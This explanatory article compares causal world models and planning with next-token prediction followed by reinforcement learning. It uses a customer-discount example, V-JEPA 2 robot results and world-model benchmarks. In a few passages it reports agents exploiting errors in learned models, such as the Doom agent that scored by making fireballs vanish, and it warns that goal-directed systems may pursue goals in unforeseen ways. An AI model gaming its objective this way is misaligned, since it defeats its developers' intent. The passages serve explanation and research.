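# Causal world models and goal-directed AI: what planning adds to prediction, for business and for safety

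## What prediction, world models, causal knowledge and goals mean

A causal world model predicts how an environment will change if someone acts on it. An AI system is goal-directed when it chooses actions because they bring about an outcome, and changes those actions when the goal or the way to reach it changes. Today's best-known AI systems were first trained for a different task, predicting text. For a business, the difference between prediction and goal-directed action is the difference between forecasting which customers will leave and deciding what to do about it. The difference also matters for safety, because a system that chooses actions for their effects may reach its goal in ways its developers never considered. Researchers disagree on whether AI systems should have world models built in, whether further training will give text predictors the same abilities, and whether AI should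 pursue goals at all.

### Next-token prediction

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In next-token prediction, developers give a model text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where the bar means "given". To generate text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

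This objective has no term for truth or for the consequences of an action, though the text contains plenty of information about both. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that large text collections are full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so a model that predicts such text well may come to represent some of that structure.

### Three things called a world model

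In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and prepare for situations before they arose. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularized the term "world model" in machine learning. The paper described neural networks that predicted the next moment of a video game from the current one and the player's action, and agents that used those networks to play.

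Researchers now use the phrase for at least three different things.

One kind of world model is a representation of the present state, such as the position of the pieces for a chess program, or which customers have complained and which contracts are about to run out for a company. Such a representation predicts nothing by itself. Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing experiment compared driving with and without a predictive network. One network compressed each video frame into 32 numbers. A very simple controller that received only those numbers wobbled and missed sharp corners, with an average score of 632 on a task that counts as solved at 900. When the controller also received the internal state of a second network, which predicted the next frame, the average rose to 906. Some of that gain may come from memory, since this internal state also summarises past frames.

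"World model" can also mean a transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this narrow sense to reinforcement learning researchers, who usually pair the function with one that predicts reward. In most real settings, part of the state is hidden, and the system has to infer it from past observations. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "simulator" for a model whose predictions remain usable when chained over many steps, change sensibly when the actions change, and follow the rules of the domain. A model may be accurate one step ahead and still fail as a simulator, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction and the errors build up.

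Another group of systems, including OpenAI's Sora, Google DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos, generates video and three-dimensional scenes. Zidan and colleagues note that Sora's release started an argument over whether a video generator is a world model at all. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and when the camera pans back, the love seat has become a sofa. The generator had produced what was likely to look right next, without keeping track of what was in the room. Some newer systems keep a map of the scene and update it as they generate. But even a perfectly consistent video can't guide action if the action is not one of the model's inputs. Zhu explains that a model trained on video without action labels averages over whatever the people in the footage happened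 to do. Genie is a borderline case, because it infers likely actions from unlabelled video and lets a user steer with them.

A planner needs a forecast for each available action. Only the transition function provides this, so the term "world model" is best kept for that function.

### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

A transition function can be wrong in a way that no amount of extra data will fix. The standard explanation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) divides causal questions into three levels.

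The lowest level is association, or observing, which concerns how seeing X changes what one should expect of Y. For example, a shop's records show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The conditional probability P(y | x) captures all there is to know at this level.

The next level up is intervention, which covers questions such as "What happens to sales if the shop doubles its price?" Pearl writes the probability of an outcome y under an intervention as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets X to the value x rather than observing it. Old sales data are not enough to answer the question, because whatever caused past price rises may also have affected sales. A factor that influences both an action and its apparent result is called a confounder.

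The top level is counterfactual reasoning, which means imagining how a particular case with a known outcome would have turned out if something had been different. For example, would a patient's headache have stopped without the aspirin they took? Even a good experiment leaves such questions open, because nobody can rerun the same afternoon for the same patient without the drug.

A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher levels. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes each step up as requiring stronger assumptions or further data. Pearl concluded that AI systems which only fit patterns in observed data stay on the bottom level, however large the data set. His argument applies to learning from observation alone, and does not restrict systems that act. By his account, children learn the effects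 of interventions by playing with things, and automated planners learn them by carrying out their actions. His argument also leaves open how much a system can learn from text in which people report their own experiments.

### A discount that seems to drive customers away

A company has 1,000 customers whose subscriptions are about to expire. Half are at risk of leaving and half are secure. Account managers can tell the groups apart, and they give most of their discounts to the at-risk customers.

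| Customers | Discount | Number | Renewed | Renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | Yes | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| At risk | No | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Secure | Yes | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Secure | No | 400 | 360 | 90% |

The discount raises the renewal rate by ten percentage points among at-risk customers and by five among secure ones. But suppose an analyst's records show only who got a discount and who renewed. Of the 500 customers who got one, 295 (59%) renewed, compared with 400 (80%) of the 500 who didn't. The renewal rate is 21 points lower among customers who got the discount.

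If the company gave every customer a discount, half would renew at a rate of 50% and half at 95%, for an overall rate of 72.5%. If it gave no discounts, the rates would be 40% and 90%, or 65% overall. The discount therefore raises the renewal rate by 7.5 percentage points. An executive who read the two-column records and abolished discounts would see renewals fall from the current 695 to 650.

Risk of leaving is the confounder. It makes a discount more likely and renewal less likely, so the discounted group contains mostly people who were on their way out. Pearl's adjustment formula repairs this by changing the weights:

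P(renew | do(discount)) = Σ P(renew | discount, z) × P(z)

Here z stands for the type of customer, and the sum runs over both types. The formula weights each type by its share of all customers, which gives 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.725. The raw figure uses the same renewal rates but weights each type by its share of the customers who received a discount, which gives 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.59.

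A predictor trained on the two columns would forecast correctly for customers from the same records. For a customer who had received a discount, the correct forecast is 59%, and more data would only make that estimate more precise. But the predictor would misjudge the effects of a change in policy, by 13.5 points for discounting everyone and by 15 points for discounting no one. These errors run in opposite directions, which makes a helpful discount look harmful.

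A second, less obvious error occurs when the predictor has the risk column but ignores discounts. It will forecast a 48% renewal rate for at-risk customers, because the managers gave discounts to four in five of them. That forecast holds as long as the managers keep giving discounts at that rate, but if they stop, the true rate drops to 40%. Zhu describes the same averaging over past behaviour in video models.

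The formula works only if risk is the sole confounder. If managers also favoured customers who had phoned to complain, and nobody recorded the complaints, the corrected figures would be wrong too. Pearl acknowledges that no test on the same data can confirm or refute a set of assumptions this simple. A more reliable method is to assign discounts by coin toss, so that managers' judgement no longer affects who gets one. Ha and Schmidhuber did something similar, though perhaps not for this reason. They collected their racing data from 10,000 runs in which an agent acted at random, so nothing about the track could have influenced its choice of action.

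Even the coin toss can't fully answer third-level questions. *Unit Selection* (Li and Pearl, 2022) sorts customers into four types: those who buy only with an incentive, those who buy either way, those who never buy, and those whom the incentive puts off. No one can observe a customer's type, because that would require seeing the same person both with and without the offer. Among the at-risk customers, 50% renew with a discount, so the first two types must add up to 50%. Without a discount, 40% renew, so those who renew either way and those whom a discount puts off must add up to 40%. The share whom a discount wins over could therefore be anything from 10% to 50%. Of the 200 at-risk customers who took a discount and renewed, it may have won over as few as 40 or as many as all 200. If the company can safely assume that discounts put nobody off, the number is 40.

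This uncertainty is often harmless. In an example with invented dollar amounts, Li and Pearl imagine a car maker that earns $45,000 by making an offer to a buyer who needed it, wastes $5,000 on one who would have bought anyway, and loses $50,000 when the offer drives a buyer away. With those payoffs, the unknown shares cancel out, and the averages from an ordinary experiment are enough to choose whom to target. Then they suppose that an unneeded offer costs another $2,000 later because it teaches a loyal buyer to wait for incentives, a familiar problem for businesses that run regular sales. The shares no longer cancel out, and the experiment is no longer enough to determine the profit without a further assumption.

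### Planning

Planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences over several steps. The system predicts the outcome of each of several candidate sequences of actions and scores those outcomes against the goal. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens, and plans again from the new situation. Engineers call this loop model predictive control and have long used it with equations they wrote by hand. Zhu describes newer versions that use a learned model instead.

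A planner may discard the rest of a plan after one step because its model is imperfect and the world is partly unpredictable. A fresh observation corrects for both before errors accumulate. Without such checks, a system may choose actions that work only because of the model's mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case from Ha and Schmidhuber's work on the video game Doom. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of the game. It scored highly there by making the fireballs go out, which cannot happen in the real game. Training inside a model can also succeed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) records that an agent trained entirely in the imitation then played the real game without further practice.

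The loop's horizon is how far ahead it looks, and changing the horizon can reverse a decision. Suppose Li and Pearl's car maker is considering a group in which 12% would buy only with the offer and 88% would buy regardless. The offer brings in an immediate profit of about $1,000 per person (0.12 × $45,000 less 0.88 × $5,000), but loses $760 per person once the later cost of spoiling loyal buyers is included. A myopic agent, which pursues only the immediate result of its next action, would therefore make the offer, while an agent with a longer horizon would not. Longer horizons take more computation, though. With three possible actions a month, there are 531,441 different plans for a year, so practical planners search only a small part of the possibilities.

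Other systems choose actions without searching. In reinforcement learning, training makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. A model-free agent learns this way which action to take in each situation, without building an explicit model of what its actions do. A model-based agent consults such a model when it acts. If the company's goal changes from maximising renewals to maximising profit, a model-based agent can keep its model of customers and score the predictions differently, whereas a model-free agent has to learn new behaviour from new rewards. However, the model-free agent acts quickly and has no explicit model whose errors could mislead it.

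Many systems fall between the two. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent used the state of a predictive network at every step, but it never compared possible futures before steering. Their Doom agent learned inside a model and then acted without searching through it. Zhu treats this second approach as planning in advance, because the agent acts on habits it learned in the model instead of searching.

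### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Three programs might have the job of keeping customers. The simplest sends everyone a discount thirty days before the contract ends, whether or not discounts work. The second measures results and stops sending discounts to groups in which they make no difference. The third has a renewal target to meet, and when the finance department cancels all discounts, it arranges phone calls or gets a billing error fixed instead. Goal-directedness increases with the range of obstacles a system can work around, the variety of goals it can take up, and how far ahead it plans, with no obvious point in this series at which it begins. A system can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. For example, a program may find inventive ways to secure today's renewal without taking next year's into account.

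A single system can also vary in how far ahead it plans. Chu and colleagues describe agents that mostly react one step at a time and simulate several steps ahead only when a task requires comparing alternatives.

Developers pre-train frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose systems, on next-token prediction, then fine-tune them and train them by reinforcement on tasks. These models therefore lie somewhere between pure pattern prediction and pure planning. Even pre-training is less passive than it sounds. Zhu shows that if a text records a task followed by alternating observations and actions, a next-token predictor has to learn both what the people in the record tend to do and what tends to follow. It learns the first by predicting the actions and the second by predicting the observations. What it learns from the observations is a kind of transition function, with the same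 risks of confounding as the discount records.

The renewals example shows what each stage of training contributes. A model pre-trained on the account managers' files will imitate them, offering discounts to about 80% of at-risk customers and 20% of secure ones. If the company then rewards it for every renewal without deducting the cost of discounts, it will drift towards offering everyone a discount. Its behaviour now helps produce renewals, and it learned that behaviour by trial and error rather than imitation. This doesn't show whether it would change course if discounts stopped working. The training could have given it a model of customers that it uses to choose, or only a strong habit of offering discounts, and the two would look the same in the company's ordinary business.

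## The view that AI needs a built-in world model to plan with

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of building AI around an explicit transition function and planning with it. He spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist and left in November 2025 to found AMI, a company that develops world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said in a talk in Paris in July 2026 that large language models are useful, handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, but will not lead to real intelligence. Danijar Hafner, the lead author of the Dreamer papers, and Eric Xing, the president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, also put a world model at the centre of their systems. They differ from LeCun on what the model should predict and how an agent should use it.

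### Why text might not be enough

LeCun argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument more formally, treating a text x as a partial trace of some state of the world s, which produces the text with probability P(x | s). Many different states can produce the same words. "She put the glass on the table" is true whether the glass stands in the middle or half over the edge, and a robot that has to pick it up needs to know which. However much text a learner has, it may therefore be unable to identify the state behind the words, or the rules by which states change, without other data or further assumptions. Xing's example, reported by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), is swimming, which nobody learns from theory alone.

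The comparison with a child is weaker evidence than it seems, because the amount of visual data can't be the whole difference between children and AI models. A four-year-old awake twelve hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience. LeCun and his colleagues at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of video, and the robot arms it controlled still failed to grasp a box three times out of four. Children also handle things and see what happens, which is how Pearl says they learn the effects of interventions.

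Another argument is that errors build up. Each token that a language model produces depends on the earlier ones, including any mistakes. If each step is right with probability p and nothing repairs a mistake, the chance of getting through n steps without one is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, so it doesn't describe a model that finds and fixes its mistakes. The formula also applies to a world model that uses its own predictions as inputs. Alaswad and colleagues accept that world models make errors too, but argue that a system with an explicit state has an advantage because it can compare its prediction with what it then observes and correct the state.

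The argument from foresight is the strongest of these. A system that can't predict the consequences of an action has to try it to find out, which WAM's report on Xing's institute says can be costly, slow or difficult to reverse. A transition function takes the action as an input, so the system can predict the result before acting. Alaswad and colleagues liken this to Pearl's do-operator. They add that a world model trained only on passive records may still learn spurious correlations. A transition function fitted to the two-column discount records would do so.

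Alaswad and colleagues tested the value of an explicit state with FLUX, a game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. They converted the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. The agents won about 79% of games, compared with 11% for language models that played from text. The language models made invalid moves and lost track of the state of play. The comparison was uneven because the agents had practised this game in a simulator built directly from its rules. The result shows how much a good simulator can help, but not that a system could learn one by observation. It also weakens the argument about text a little, since here a written description contained all the rules for how the game's state changes.

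### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent its input. A JEPA predicts the encoding of what comes next instead of the picture itself. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a field. The path of a moving object is predictable, but the exact position of each blade of grass is not, and a network that has to predict every pixel spends effort on the grass.

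LeCun and his colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on a million hours of video. The model's encoder divides a frame into a 16-by-16 grid and describes each cell with 1,408 numbers. The total is about 360,000 numbers, more than the frame's 197,000 colour values, so the encoding is not a compressed picture. It differs from the picture in what training encourages it to represent. During training, the developers removed patches from each clip. The encoder processed the rest, and a second network, the predictor, had to produce the encodings of the missing patches.

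This training could fail if the encoder produced the same numbers for every frame, a problem researchers call collapse. The predictor would always be right, but a planner would score every action equally, because every outcome would have the same encoding. V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by taking the correct answers from a separate copy of the encoder, which changes slowly as a running average of the original. Training never adjusts that copy directly to make the answers easier to predict.

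At this point the model can fill gaps in a video but has no information about what actions cause. The developers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. They described each action with seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opened or closed. Given the current encoding, the arm's position and an action, the predictor had to produce the encoding of the frame a quarter of a second later. The developers also trained it to make two predictions in a row, using the first output as the next input, to slow the build-up of errors. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or task labels.

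To use the model, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into a goal encoding, z_goal, and the current camera image into z_now. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z_now) − z_goal‖₁

where P is the predicted encoding after T actions (the arm's position is also an input). The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Suppose encodings had only two numbers and the goal was (4, 1). An action with a predicted result of (3, 1) would be at distance 1, and one with a predicted result of (1, 3) at distance 5, so the planner would prefer the first.

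The planner cannot try every possible movement, so it uses the cross-entropy method. It draws several hundred candidate action sequences at random, keeps those with the smallest predicted distances, draws new candidates that resemble them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action before planning again, as in model predictive control.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

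Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements and does not plan. The figures below are success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
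| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Reach while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Reach while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With so few trials, a difference of ten points means little, but most of these gaps are much larger. They still don't isolate the value of planning, because the two systems also differ in design and training data. Octo was trained on more robot data, with over a million recorded movements before the developers adapted it to the same arm.

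Nvidia's Cosmos, the video generator mentioned earlier, offers a closer comparison. Assran and colleagues adapted it to predict the results of the arm's actions and gave it the same search method. In one laboratory, Cosmos succeeded at 80% of reaching tasks but never picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials there and the box in 50%. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. The result supports LeCun's claim that predicting pixels is a wasteful way to plan. It doesn't show whether Cosmos would have done as well with an equal number of candidates, which would have taken it about 40 minutes per action.

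These experiments involved very little long-range planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. For picking and placing, a person had already worked out the order of the steps, which is a large part of what planning usually means. The person supplied photographs of the object in the gripper and then near its destination as intermediate goals, and the system took four actions toward the first, ten toward the second and four toward the final goal.

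JEPAs also vary a lot in performance. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) compares V-JEPA 2.1, the successor model, with a version that represents a scene as a set of objects. On a simulated robot arm, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2% of attempts overall and in none of the attempts to place an object. The object-based version succeeded in 86.1% of attempts overall and 76.7% of those to place an object. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a different predictor raised its overall rate to 58.3%, so much of its shortfall came from its original predictor. *Slot-JEPA* tests its own system in an environment adapted for the paper, so other groups may find a smaller gap.

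### Predicting pixels and practising in a simulator

Other developers accept the extra computation needed to generate images. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which The Indian Express covered at its release in October 2026, produces realistic scenes with sound in real time, and users can change them by typing instructions while the simulation runs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates up to a minute of video along a camera path set by the user. Most of this output is meant for people to watch. A planner like V-JEPA 2's needs thousands of predicted futures for each action, so a model that generates one future in real time is still far too slow for it.

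Xing's PAN 2, released in November 2026, takes a starting scene and a written description of an action, and produces a video of what may happen next. As WAM describes, it combines elements of both approaches. It first predicts how an internal representation of the world will change, then reconstructs the visible scene from that representation. Xing's team says the reconstruction lets people check the predicted scene against what really happens. A JEPA lacks this check during training because its predictions are encodings, which training compares only with other encodings. If the encoder leaves out something important, such as a crack in a cup, training won't reveal the error.

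*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner and two colleagues, presented Dreamer 4 in 2025. The developers first train a world model to predict what follows from each action. An agent then practises inside the model by reinforcement learning and afterwards acts without searching, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent did.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with planning at the moment of action, in which the world model remains part of the agent. A Dreamer agent can react quickly, which suits a fast game, whereas V-JEPA 2's planner is slow but can pursue a new goal from a new photograph without further training.

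World models can also be combined with a language model. In one experiment, DeepMind researchers had the language model Gemini 4 Argon break tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulate them, to try out robot scenarios before running them in reality. DeepMind calls such hybrids a promising path, but they leave the choice of steps to a language model, which LeCun considers the wrong foundation.

### When an encoding matches the world

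Planning by distance works only if distances between encodings reflect distances between the actual states. If two nearby positions of a robot arm have very different encodings, the planner will take a detour or miss the goal. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives conditions under which this can't happen.

LeJEPA is a simplified JEPA that trains on pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. Let z be the true variables behind an observation, for example the angles of an arm's joints, and let z′ be their values in the paired observation. The camera turns z into pixels and the encoder turns the pixels into an encoding, h(z). Training then solves this problem:

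minimise the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², with h(z) following a standard Gaussian distribution

The first part makes the encodings of paired observations similar. The second requires the encodings of the whole data set to form a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, which prevents them from collapsing to a constant, since a constant has no spread.

According to the theorem, h(z) = Qz at the optimum, where Q is a rotation or a reflection. The encoder may rotate or flip the space of true variables, but it doesn't stretch or bend it, so it preserves all distances. Klindt and colleagues also prove that a planner using these encodings would choose the same actions as one that could see the true variables, if the costs don't depend on direction and the planner has the correct transition function.

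The guarantee holds under demanding conditions. The true variables must be independent of each other, their overall distribution must stay the same over time, and random noise must enter by simple addition. They must also follow a Gaussian distribution and change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between the paired values. The encoding must have as many dimensions as there are true variables.

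The proof uses the fact that any encoding of such variables splits into a straight-line part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Across a pair of observations, the straight-line part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. An encoding with half its variance in the quadratic part would have a correlation of only 0.855, so training can always improve it by removing the curvature. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds satisfying the first three conditions, only those with Gaussian variables give this guarantee. If training stops short of the optimum, the possible error grows gradually with the shortfall.

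They then tried the method on a simulated arm with two joints, using only images. In one version, they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, which covers the possible positions evenly in all directions. In the other, the images came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained agent moved the arm towards goals. They measured how well the encodings matched the angles with R², which is 1 for a perfect linear match and around 0 for none. R² reached 0.95 with the Gaussian data but never exceeded 0.50 with the goal-seeking data.

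Tech Times (2026) and other press accounts compare these two figures, but the comparison is incomplete. The 0.50 measures how well the true angles predict the encoding. Predicting the angles from the encoding worked better, with an R² of 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other at the best setting, so much of the information was still there in a distorted form. With pairs of consecutive frames, however, the encoding contained almost no information about one of the joints. The distortion also affected planning. In a test of straight paths between 30 pairs of positions, the encoder trained on goal-seeking data produced worse paths, while the other encoder did about as well as a planner with access to the true angles.

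The goal-seeking data broke several of the theorem's conditions at once, so we can't tell from the test which of them mattered most. The difficulty is still a practical one, because most records of skilled work come from people pursuing goals, who visit a narrow range of situations. Klindt and colleagues recommend gathering data by something close to a random walk. This resembles the coin toss in the renewals example, but here randomness is used to spread the data over situations that a competent agent would rarely enter.

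Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that observation alone can't establish whether the variables behind real scenes are Gaussian. Their theorem covers only the encoder, but a planner also needs to predict what each action does to the encoding. They leave a guarantee for that prediction to future work.

### How easily present models break

Five days before that paper appeared, Maes and colleagues, a group that also included LeCun and Balestriero, published a benchmark for world models. They used a simulated task called Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. All the models trained on recordings of expert play. For each test, they took a starting position and a goal 25 steps apart in the same recorded run, and gave the planner 50 steps to reach the goal. LeWorldModel and PLDM are JEPAs, and DINO-WM adds a predictor to an existing image encoder.

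| Source of start and goal | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random runs | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Random runs, agent's colour changed | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Random runs, background colour changed | 6% | 6% | 10% |

The 50.8% was already measured on unfamiliar positions, although Tech Times describes it as performance under clean conditions. The fall from 94% shows how much the models depended on situations that experts get into. The further fall after a change of colour is more worrying, since colour has no effect on how the block moves. LeWorldModel performed better with green backgrounds than with red or blue ones. The target marker is green, and Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relied on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task.

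Their results also undermine the common practice of evaluating world models by how accurately they predict the next state. On Push-T, the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A planner needs to rank its options correctly, and a small error in an important detail can reverse a ranking.

Even in familiar settings, planning did not consistently beat imitation. LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of Push-T trials, compared with 75% for a system that copied expert actions. On another task, which involved moving a cube, the imitator succeeded in 84% of trials and LeWorldModel in 72%. A fifth system, TD-MPC2, succeeded in only 12% of Push-T trials after training on fixed recordings, though it did well on other tasks when it could act and learn from the results. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the recordings, for which its predictions were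 wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had similarly exploited its model's mistakes when it put out the fireballs.

The models in this benchmark trained on recordings of a single task, so their failures are weak evidence of how a model trained on a million hours of video, as V-JEPA 2 was, would handle a change in background colour. Maes and colleagues expect that better generalisation may need both new designs and larger scale.

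### Short horizons

V-JEPA 2 has its own weaknesses. Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which way "left" or "forward" is for the arm. In one reaching test, the action the model rated best pointed in the right direction but was only about half as long as the correct one. Replanning after every step makes up for such errors. The system also needs its goals as photographs, which is awkward for users who would rather give instructions in words.

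Assran and colleagues say longer plans are harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows quickly. Such plans include picking up and placing an object without photographs of the intermediate steps supplied by a person.

Generated worlds have a similar limit. Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, DeepMind acknowledges that "visual details and object permanence can still shift or drift over time". The drift gets worse in longer simulations, after several complicated edits, and when the user moves around the scene.

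## The view that prediction followed by reinforcement learning is enough

The leading AI laboratories build their main systems by pre-training a large network on text and other data, then training it further by reinforcement learning. They have not built these systems around a separate world model. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI attributes its flagship model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Supporters of this approach expect the network to learn whatever it needs to know about cause and effect, first because that knowledge helps it predict text and later because it helps it earn rewards.

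### Predicting text by modelling what produced it

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known case for the first stage, prediction, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He said that prediction is a matter of statistics, but that to compress those statistics a model has to work out what in the world produces them.

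The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a standard coding method can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts better needs fewer bits per token on average, and pre-training minimizes that average.

Suppose a text contains many sums, such as 347 + 586 = 933. A model that has learned only how large the answers tend to be needs about ten bits to encode each one. A model that can add needs almost none, and a method for adding takes up much less of the network than memorised answers for all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. Sutskever extends this reasoning to people, whose thoughts, feelings and ideas produce what they write. He expects a good enough predictor to infer those too.

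Patel objected that a model trained to imitate people could at best match them. Sutskever replied that one could ask it what a person of great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might be able to extrapolate from the people it has learned about, though only up to a point.

The compression argument shows that modelling the source of a text is a good way to predict it. It doesn't show that training will find that model, since shortcuts can also reduce prediction errors. Experiments with board games and orbits have tested whether networks learn the model or the shortcuts. Also, the source of most text is people describing the world, so a predictor may learn what account managers believe about discounts instead of what discounts do.

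Sutskever never claimed that prediction alone would be enough. He told Patel that the final form of artificial general intelligence would probably differ from the methods of the time. He has since left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he now expects that scaling models up a hundredfold would help but not transform what they can do.

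### Plans and results in text

Text also records what happened when people acted. Laboratory reports describe experiments and their results, and people on software forums try proposed fixes and report whether they worked. These are second-hand accounts of interventions, the kind of evidence that Pearl says passive observation lacks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict the effects of actions in simulated environments described in words. Given the history so far and an action, a model had to predict the environment's next response exactly. In a simulation of school science tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time without examples and 73% with three. Some of that improvement may come from learning the expected wording, because a correct prediction in different words counted as wrong.

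Li and colleagues then further trained two much smaller pre-trained models on 40,000 recorded runs of each simulation. Both reached more than 98% on the science tasks and on household tasks. In a simulated online shop, they reached only 77% and 79%, even with 70,000 recorded runs.

The predictions also stayed accurate over several steps in the simpler settings. Li and colleagues let AI agents act inside one of the learned models, then replayed the same actions in the original environment. In the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as the agents did when acting directly in the original environment. In the shop, they succeeded 67% as often. Pre-training on text gave the models a useful start, but the high accuracy came from training on records of actions and results in each environment.

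### How rewards change a language model

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, picking each token at random according to its current probabilities. A program or another model scores the attempts, for example by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on software. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the better-scoring attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

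The basic policy-gradient formula is

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇ log π_θ(τ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, τ for an attempt, R(τ) for its reward and π_θ(τ) for the probability that the model produces it. J is the average reward, ∇ gives the change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over the model's own attempts. Developers often replace R with R − R̄, where R̄ is the average reward for several attempts at the same task. This makes the change less noisy without altering its average direction.

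Suppose a model has learned from the account managers to offer a discount 80% of the time and to check the bill for mistakes 20% of the time. It makes two attempts with similar customers. In the first, it checks the bill and the customer renews, for a reward of 1. In the second, it offers a discount and the customer leaves, for a reward of 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 gives the attempts weights of +0.5 and −0.5. If the model's only parameters are a score for each option, one step of size 1 raises the probability of checking the bill from 20% to 29%. In practice, developers use far smaller steps and many more attempts, since the first customer might have renewed anyway.

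If both attempts had failed, both weights would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. This is the main reason for pre-training first. An untrained network that picks from 100,000 tokens has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a particular ten-token answer. A pre-trained model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning can learn from that success.

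This training also avoids the confounding in the discount records, because the model randomly chooses which action to try in a given situation, much as with the coin toss in the earlier example. Over many attempts, differences in reward therefore reflect the effects of the actions, if the attempts take place in the real environment or an accurate simulation of it.

However, the formula has no term for predicting what an action will do. It rewards whatever computation leads to good choices, so the method is model-free even if the network it trains develops a world model.

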